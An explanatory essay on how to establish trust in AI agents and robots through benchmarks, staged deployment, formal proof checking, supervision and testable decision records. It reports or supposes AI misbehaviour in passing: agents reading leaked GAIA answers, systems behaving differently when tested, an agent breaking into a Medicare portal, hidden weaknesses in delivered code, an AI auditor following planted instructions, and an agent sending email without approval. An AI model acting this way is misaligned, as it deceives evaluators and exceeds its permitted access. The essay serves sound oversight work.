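Results on the Remote Labor Index show how quickly evidence about ability can go out of date. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, in a paper of the same name. They gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who gave up on using agents for freelance work in 2025 has good reason to try again.

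But 41.3% is an average over many projects, not the chance that the agent will complete any particular one. The agent might succeed on nearly every logo and fail on nearly every floor plan, or the other way round. A client who needs a floor plan would learn more from ten floor plans the agent has already drawn than from the whole index.

The score makes it reasonable to try the agent on a job where a bad result would do little harm and be easy to recognise. Suppose the agent charges £5, a professional charges £200, and the client's best estimate of the agent's chance of success is 41.3%. Trying the agent first and hiring the professional if it fails costs about £122 on average. That saving disappears if the client can't tell a good floor plan from a bad one, or if a builder pours the foundations before anyone notices the mistake.

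### Why a long record can mislead

The $3/n$ rule assumes independent trials, and 300 deliveries may not be independent. If the shop sends the vehicle to the same ten addresses 30 times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the address, the shop has in effect run about ten trials. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%. Using more vehicles doesn't necessarily help, since a hundred vehicles with the same software have the same faults. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together.

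Even independent trials are evidence only about the conditions in which they took place. A summer of successful deliveries is little evidence that a system can handle icy pavements, so a shop that needs to know has to test it on ice. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability holds only while the operating conditions stay much the same.

Retesting after every change, which Pan and colleagues also recommend, limits the evidence available for any one version. If the manufacturer updates the vehicle's software every month and the shop makes 20 deliveries a day, each version makes about 600 trips. If the shop restarted the count with each update, it could never show a failure rate below 0.5%.

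Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, partly because splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions. The combined record measures how safe the fleet has been, but it is evidence that the newest version is safe only if updates rarely make the cars less safe. Waymo therefore tests each new version separately before release. A shop could similarly keep the old record as background evidence, repeat the tests whose results the update might change, and watch the first few hundred trips closely.

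A benchmark can also fail to measure what its name suggests. Nearly half of the original airline tasks in τ-bench contained errors, so an agent could lose marks for a correct answer. Other mistakes make agents look better than they are. Researchers at Princeton University found that their test software had left the correct GAIA answers in a folder that the agents could open. In many cases, agents had also gone straight to websites that held copies of the answers. A score achieved by looking up the answers is not evidence that an agent can do the research.

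Some systems may behave differently because they are being tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. Engineers designed that software to detect tests, but an AI agent might recognise a test from clues that nobody meant to leave. In the GAIA tests, some folder names included the benchmark's name until Princeton University removed it. More trials don't solve this problem, because an agent that behaves well only in tests can pass any number of them. Testers have to make tests hard to distinguish from real work and compare the results with records of what the system does in use.

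### Starting with tasks that can safely fail

Some evidence can come only from real use. The shop can gather it by first using an unproven vehicle where a failure would do little harm, then widening the task as the record grows. The table shows one way to do this for the grocery delivery.

| Stage | What limits the harm | What the shop requires before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Closed track | No members of the public are present | The vehicle passes every staged encounter |
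| Two quiet streets, with an operator walking alongside | The operator can stop the vehicle | 300 trips in a row in which the operator never has to step in |
| The same streets, alone, carrying cheap groceries | Traffic is light and the load is easy to replace | 600 more trips, with no injuries and few late bags |
| All twelve streets, 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. | The vehicle avoids snow and stops when uncertain | The shop keeps counting, and goes back a stage after a collision or a major update |

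An unreliable vehicle is likely to fail early, while an operator is there to stop it. A vehicle that fails on one trip in 20 has a 95% chance of failing at least once in its first 60 trips. The shop should count each intervention by the operator as a failure unless it can show that the vehicle would have coped alone, because otherwise 300 accompanied trips may show only the operator's skill.

Waymo expanded in a similar way. According to IIHS, it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed two years later and Los Angeles the year after that, and in 2024 Waymo started operating on a limited scale in Austin. IIHS calculated the driverless crash rate using only the 64 of Waymo's 89 reportable crashes that happened without a human supervisor.

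Firms can also use test scores to decide when an agent is ready to move from a pilot to real work. Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting minimum scores for consistency and safety, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. In their view, a 90% success rate may be good enough for an assistant, but if nobody can predict the other 10% of cases, the agent is not fit to work alone.

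Moving too slowly can also do harm. If driverless cars do prevent four in five injury crashes, every year of delay leaves people injured who could have been safe. Waymo cites a later RAND study, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument holds only if the cars are already at least slightly safer, which the early stages can help establish.

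Introducing a system in stages works poorly when one failure can do enormous damage, because the first failure may come at any stage. A firm therefore has to limit what the system can reach as well as how often it acts. If the firm wants an AI agent to maintain its customer database, it could first give the agent a copy, so that the real data would survive if the agent deleted everything. It could then let the agent read the real database, and later let it change ten records at a time, with a backup the agent can't touch.

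## Can supervision or checking the result replace a verified ability?

A backup lets the firm undo an agent's bad change to the customer database, but only if somebody notices the change. The firm can verify the agent's ability before giving it the work, supervise it during the work, or check the result afterwards. The table compares these three options for the grocery delivery.

| | When | What it can show | What it can miss |
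|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying the system | Before the trip | How the vehicle is likely to perform on trips like this one | Anything about tonight that differs from the tests |
| Supervising the work | During the trip | What the vehicle is doing now | Anything the operator doesn't see or can't stop in time |
| Checking the result | After the trip | Whether the right bag arrived undamaged | Anything that left no trace on the bag |

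Verification takes a lot of work in advance, since the shop needs 300 clean trips just to show a failure rate below 1%. Inspecting each bag on arrival instead would be convenient, and for some tasks checking the result is enough. The clearest recent example comes from mathematics.

### A proof that nobody had to take on trust

In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply for an instant, and the conjecture is that they focus much less at a typical moment. The proof also settles two other conjectures, Kakeya's and Stein's, in every dimension. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the model produced the proof on 18 October, and by the next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

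People could accept this proof without knowing how good the model was at mathematics. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one mechanically. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and what the proof has already established. If even one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, no matter who or what wrote it. In an article about another OpenAI proof, on the equations for moving fluids, Scientific American states that a Lean certificate "all but guarantees its correctness".

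Human experts are less dependable than computers at checking proofs. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument had problems, grew to more than 500 pages, and was not checked by computer until November 2026. When the start-up Axiom Math put the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor and correctable.

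An easy and dependable check can make an unreliable system useful. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems. A delivery vehicle that arrived 6% of the time would be useless, but a failed proof wastes only computing time, as long as nobody uses the proof before checking it. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

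noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that Lean's kernel guarantees only the statement written in Lean, so a person still has to judge whether that statement is the conjecture in the title. If a Lean statement covered only three dimensions when the conjecture covered all of them, the kernel would accept a valid proof of a weaker theorem. Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", so a careful reader checks that there are none. Four days after the 6 October release, 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates, but Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Reading a statement takes much less work than checking a long proof, although the reader has to know the field.

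The certificate also covers only the task of proving the theorem. If the task had been to explain why waves behave this way, no kernel could have checked whether the model had done it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the Lean version of an earlier OpenAI proof gives the reader no understanding. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes the October manuscripts as "raw research data", which experts then have to turn into understanding.

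### Four ways to check a finished task

Tomašev and colleagues use "verifiability" to mean the difficulty and cost of checking a task's outcome. They describe four ways to check that an agent has completed a task, and most of them are less conclusive than a formal proof checked by Lean.

The simplest way to check a result is to inspect it directly. A customer opens an egg box, or a programmer runs tests on the agent's code. Inspection takes time and covers only what the inspector looks for. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a malicious agent could deliver code that works but contains a hidden weakness for somebody to exploit later. The code could pass every test because the tests check only whether it does its job.

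A client who can't judge the result can pay for a third-party audit by a human expert, a panel or a specialised auditing agent. For example, an architect could check an AI system's floor plan. But the client then depends on the auditor's ability, and an AI auditor might follow hidden instructions in the work to approve it.

Cryptographic proof can show that a particular program ran correctly on particular data without revealing the data. A hospital could prove that it had calculated its average waiting time with an agreed formula while keeping patients' records private. The proof would not show that the records were accurate or that the formula was sensible. Producing the proof also takes extra time and computing power, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "reliability premium".

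The fourth way is to have several agents judge the same result and split a reward among those who gave the majority's answer. If five agents are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time, at five times the cost of one opinion. If all five run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. The reward could also make matters worse, because it encourages agents to predict the others' answers, and the most predictable answer may be a common error.

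If a task is too hard to check, Tomašev and colleagues suggest splitting it until somebody can check each piece. An AI system's report on the market for electric bicycles, for example, could be split into sales figures, calculations and a list of sources. But even if every piece is correct, the report could still leave out the most important competitor.

Some errors also surface long after everybody has accepted the work. In the proposed system, the agent puts down a deposit, and the client has a fixed period to dispute the result. An error that surfaces after that period only lowers the agent's reputation. That doesn't help a client who has already signed a contract containing a clause the agent mistranslated.

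Thorough checks may also be too expensive for some users. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a "luxury good", and that agents competing on price would skip checks. They want rules that make some checks compulsory, for example on financial transactions and health data.

### When checking comes too late

Discovering an error late matters if no one can undo the action. Some results are easy to check but impossible to reverse, such as an email sent to the wrong client. The table gives an example of each combination.

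| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Possible to undo | Sorting photographs into folders: look through them afterwards | Drafting a market report: have an expert read it before anyone acts on it |
| Impossible to undo | Emailing a client: read the draft before it goes | Choosing the dose of a dangerous drug: verify the system's ability first, and have a doctor review the dose |

The easiest way to make an irreversible task safer is often to separate preparing it from doing it. An agent can write the email, fill in the payment form or list the files it would delete, and then stop so that a person can check the work and discard it if necessary. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to ask for explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action.

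However, many physical actions leave no time to ask a person for approval. If a child steps in front of a delivery vehicle, the vehicle has to brake at once. Someone can check afterwards whether it stopped, but by then the child may be hurt. The shop therefore needs good evidence beforehand that the vehicle detects children and brakes for them.

Checking the result also misses harm done along the way. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was researching medical spending. Its report could have been entirely accurate, and a reader who checked every figure might never have asked how the agent got them. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish monitoring the outcome from monitoring the process, and consider process monitoring essential when how a task is done matters as much as the result. Process monitoring takes more work because a person or another program has to follow the steps.

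Unlike most work, a mathematical proof can be judged almost entirely from what is on the page. But if an agent broke into a university's computers to get more processing power, it could still hand in a flawless proof, and checking the proof would not reveal the break-in.

### Does supervision defeat the purpose of trust?

Supervision can catch problems that would not show in the result, but it seems to remove the benefit of trust, which is not having to watch. Taddeo warns that supervising every run of an algorithm would take so much time that nobody could use it, and that supervising none could endanger people's safety and rights.

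Choosing between trusting an agent and supervising it is easier if trust can be limited to particular actions. A traveller can let an agent compare flights unsupervised but insist on approving the payment. This still saves most of the work, because reading one booking is much quicker than comparing forty flights.

Another compromise is to supervise a sample. Suppose an agent decides 10,000 refund claims a month and gets 1% of them wrong. A clerk who reviews 500 at random will find about five mistakes. This gives the shop an estimate of how often the agent fails, which can help the shop decide whether to retrain it or trust it next month. But about 95 other customers will have received wrong decisions that the review didn't catch.

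Taddeo has argued for relying on AI in cybersecurity only under constant monitoring. In *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019), she, Tom McCutcheon and Luciano Floridi pointed out that attackers can tamper with a system that learns while leaving it apparently working as before, so tests before deployment may miss the problem. They recommended, among other measures, keeping a copy of the system in a controlled environment and watching for differences between the two. This could reveal tampering done after the copy was made. But if an attacker had already corrupted the training data, both versions would have the same fault, and comparing them would not reveal it.

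Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that control doesn't always conflict with trust, because someone delegating a task can trust the system and its supervision together more than the system alone. A shop with little trust in a new vehicle might still send it out if the shop trusts an operator to notice trouble and stop the vehicle in time.

The operator's ability needs evidence, just as the vehicle's does. If the vehicle makes one dangerous mistake in 100 trips and the operator stops nine in ten of those mistakes, one trip in 1,000 goes wrong. The shop can rely on that figure only if it has measured how often the operator succeeds. At 4 miles an hour, the vehicle travels about 3.6 metres in two seconds, so an operator who takes two seconds to react can't prevent a collision with someone who steps out a metre ahead.

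### How well do people supervise?

People can recognise that a machine is faulty and still do what it asks. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, by Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, describes a 2015 experiment in which 40 people, one at a time, visited a house to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a household robot received them. The robot worked properly for some visitors, but for others it carried out the wrong selection and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

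The robot then made four odd requests. It asked the visitor to throw away the friend's unopened letters and pour orange juice into a plant. It also invited the visitor to use the friend's laptop and supplied the password. Visitors who had met the faulty robot rated it significantly less trustworthy, but Salem and colleagues found no difference in how willing the two groups were to comply.

When asked to explain their decisions, 26 of the 40 participants gave answers that Salem and colleagues classed as "autopilot". One wrote that they "thought it was odd but did not question the decision". Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned being in an experiment, which is a serious problem for the study, since a person might pour juice into a researcher's plant but not into a friend's. Some also saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. With only 40 people, the study could easily have missed a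 modest difference between the groups. It does show that people don't always stop a machine they have a low opinion of.

Household robots were a novelty in 2015, and people may treat them differently once they have lived with one. But later studies of software found a related problem. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with language models in 2025.

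The effect matters because supervision improves results only if the supervisor treats right and wrong answers differently. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time and a supervisor accepts 95% of its answers, good and bad alike. Of the answers that get through, 90% are right, exactly as before. If the supervisor instead accepts 95% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones, the share rises to

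$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95}{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 98\%$$

An explanation that makes every answer more convincing leads the supervisor to approve more, but it doesn't help with this sorting.

Kim and colleagues found that people judged an AI system's answers better when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. Lumbroso cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing the system's. But participants preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require this.

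A more recent study, *Assistant or Actor* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026), looked at which actions people want to approve. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | How successful it was | Trust | Wish to approve |
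|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students brought up that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have paused. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without permission rather than that it acted badly.

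They suggest that the students reacted to the email because nobody could undo it and another person would see it. Submitting the wrong file could have done more harm, but the agent only recommended a file, and the student could still look at it. This explanation is plausible, but the agent also did worst on the email, which could account for some of the lower trust. The tasks differed in several other ways too, so the study can't isolate the effect of irreversibility.

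The students' wish to supervise the agent barely changed between tasks, with averages from 2.05 to 2.60 and no statistically significant difference. They seem to have wanted a say when the agent was about to send something, without watching everything the agent did beforehand. The study measured their preferences and did not test whether they would have spotted a mistake in the preview.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive constant approval requests may start approving them without reading. If an agent asks 200 times a day and only one request is bad, somebody who clicks "yes" every time is right 99.5% of the time but still lets the bad one through. Tomašev and colleagues recommend letting low-risk actions through and demanding more effort, such as a written justification, when an action is critical or the system is uncertain. That relies on the system's ability to recognise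 uncertain cases, which somebody also has to test.

Better agents may also make supervision harder. An operator who steps in only once a month gets little practice and may have lost the skill by the time it is needed, as the Air France pilots partly had. People who have approved 5,000 good decisions in a row also have good reason to expect the next one to be good, so they are less prepared for a mistake than people used to checking a careless agent.

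### A reason that someone can test

An approver needs something to check besides how convincing the agent sounds. Lumbroso, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that an explanation can inform a supervisor or merely win approval, and that the supervisor can't tell which from the wording alone. An agent that writes "I booked the refundable ticket because it suits you best" might be doing either.

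One proposal is that an AI agent should record, for every consequential choice, what would have changed its decision, in a form that a third party can test. For example, the agent could record that it chose a £140 refundable ticket over a £90 fixed one because the traveller's meeting might move, and that it would have chosen the fixed ticket if the date were certain. A traveller who knows that the date is certain can then correct the choice without knowing anything about how the agent works.

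A full record in Lumbroso's scheme also lists the options, who recommended which, the reason, and how confident they were. He suggests a two-part test of whether the record describes the agent's real behaviour. First, somebody who took no part in the task reads only the record and predicts whether a given change to the request would alter the choice. Then a tester gives the same version of the model both the original request and the changed one, without showing it the record.

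The table shows what might happen with the ticket.

| Change to the request | The agent chooses the fixed ticket | The agent still chooses the refundable one |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting date is certain, so the reader expects a different choice | The prediction was right | The stated reason may be mere decoration, or the agent may have a good reason that it left out |
| The airline has repainted its planes, so the reader expects the same choice | Something unrecorded affected the choice, or it varies by chance | The prediction was right |

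The first part alone would be easy to cheat, because an agent trained to win approval could learn to write records that sound reasonable. The second part compares the record with what the model does. Nobody can do this with a person, because a judge who has decided a case can't forget it and decide it again with one fact changed.

Lumbroso uses Virginia as an example of what happens without such records. Judges there who were sentencing nonviolent offenders saw a recommendation based on a risk score. They could follow or ignore it without giving a reason, as long as the sentence stayed within the guidelines. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those they gave white defendants. This pattern appeared only when economists analysed many cases together, and no record showed why any one judge had made a decision.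 Lumbroso accepts that the study doesn't show that requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap, since judges might have just written better excuses for the same sentences.

A record can pass the test and still be factually wrong. For example, the agent may reliably choose refundable tickets for uncertain meetings but have misread the traveller's calendar. Models can also omit from their stated reasons a factor that influenced the answer, and a tester will find the omission only if they happen to change that factor.

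The evidence for the proposal is thin. Lumbroso has not yet run the test on any case, and his positive examples come from his own projects. He admits that a skilled user with a capable model might have done as well without the records. When he and his collaborators audited ten of the conditions written in real use, all ten described what it would take to change course instead of what would have changed the decision. Nobody can use a statement like "Switching would take a week" to predict what the agent would do in a different case, even if the statement is true. He has more than a thousand records from about seventy projects to try the test on next.

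If the test works, it is closer to verifying the system than to supervising it, because it shows how the model behaves in cases other than the one it just handled. The test also has to happen somewhere safe. A tester can repeat the agent's choice of ticket as often as necessary if the agent cannot pay. Repeating a vehicle's decision to brake for a child requires a simulator or a closed track, which the shop would have needed anyway to verify the vehicle.
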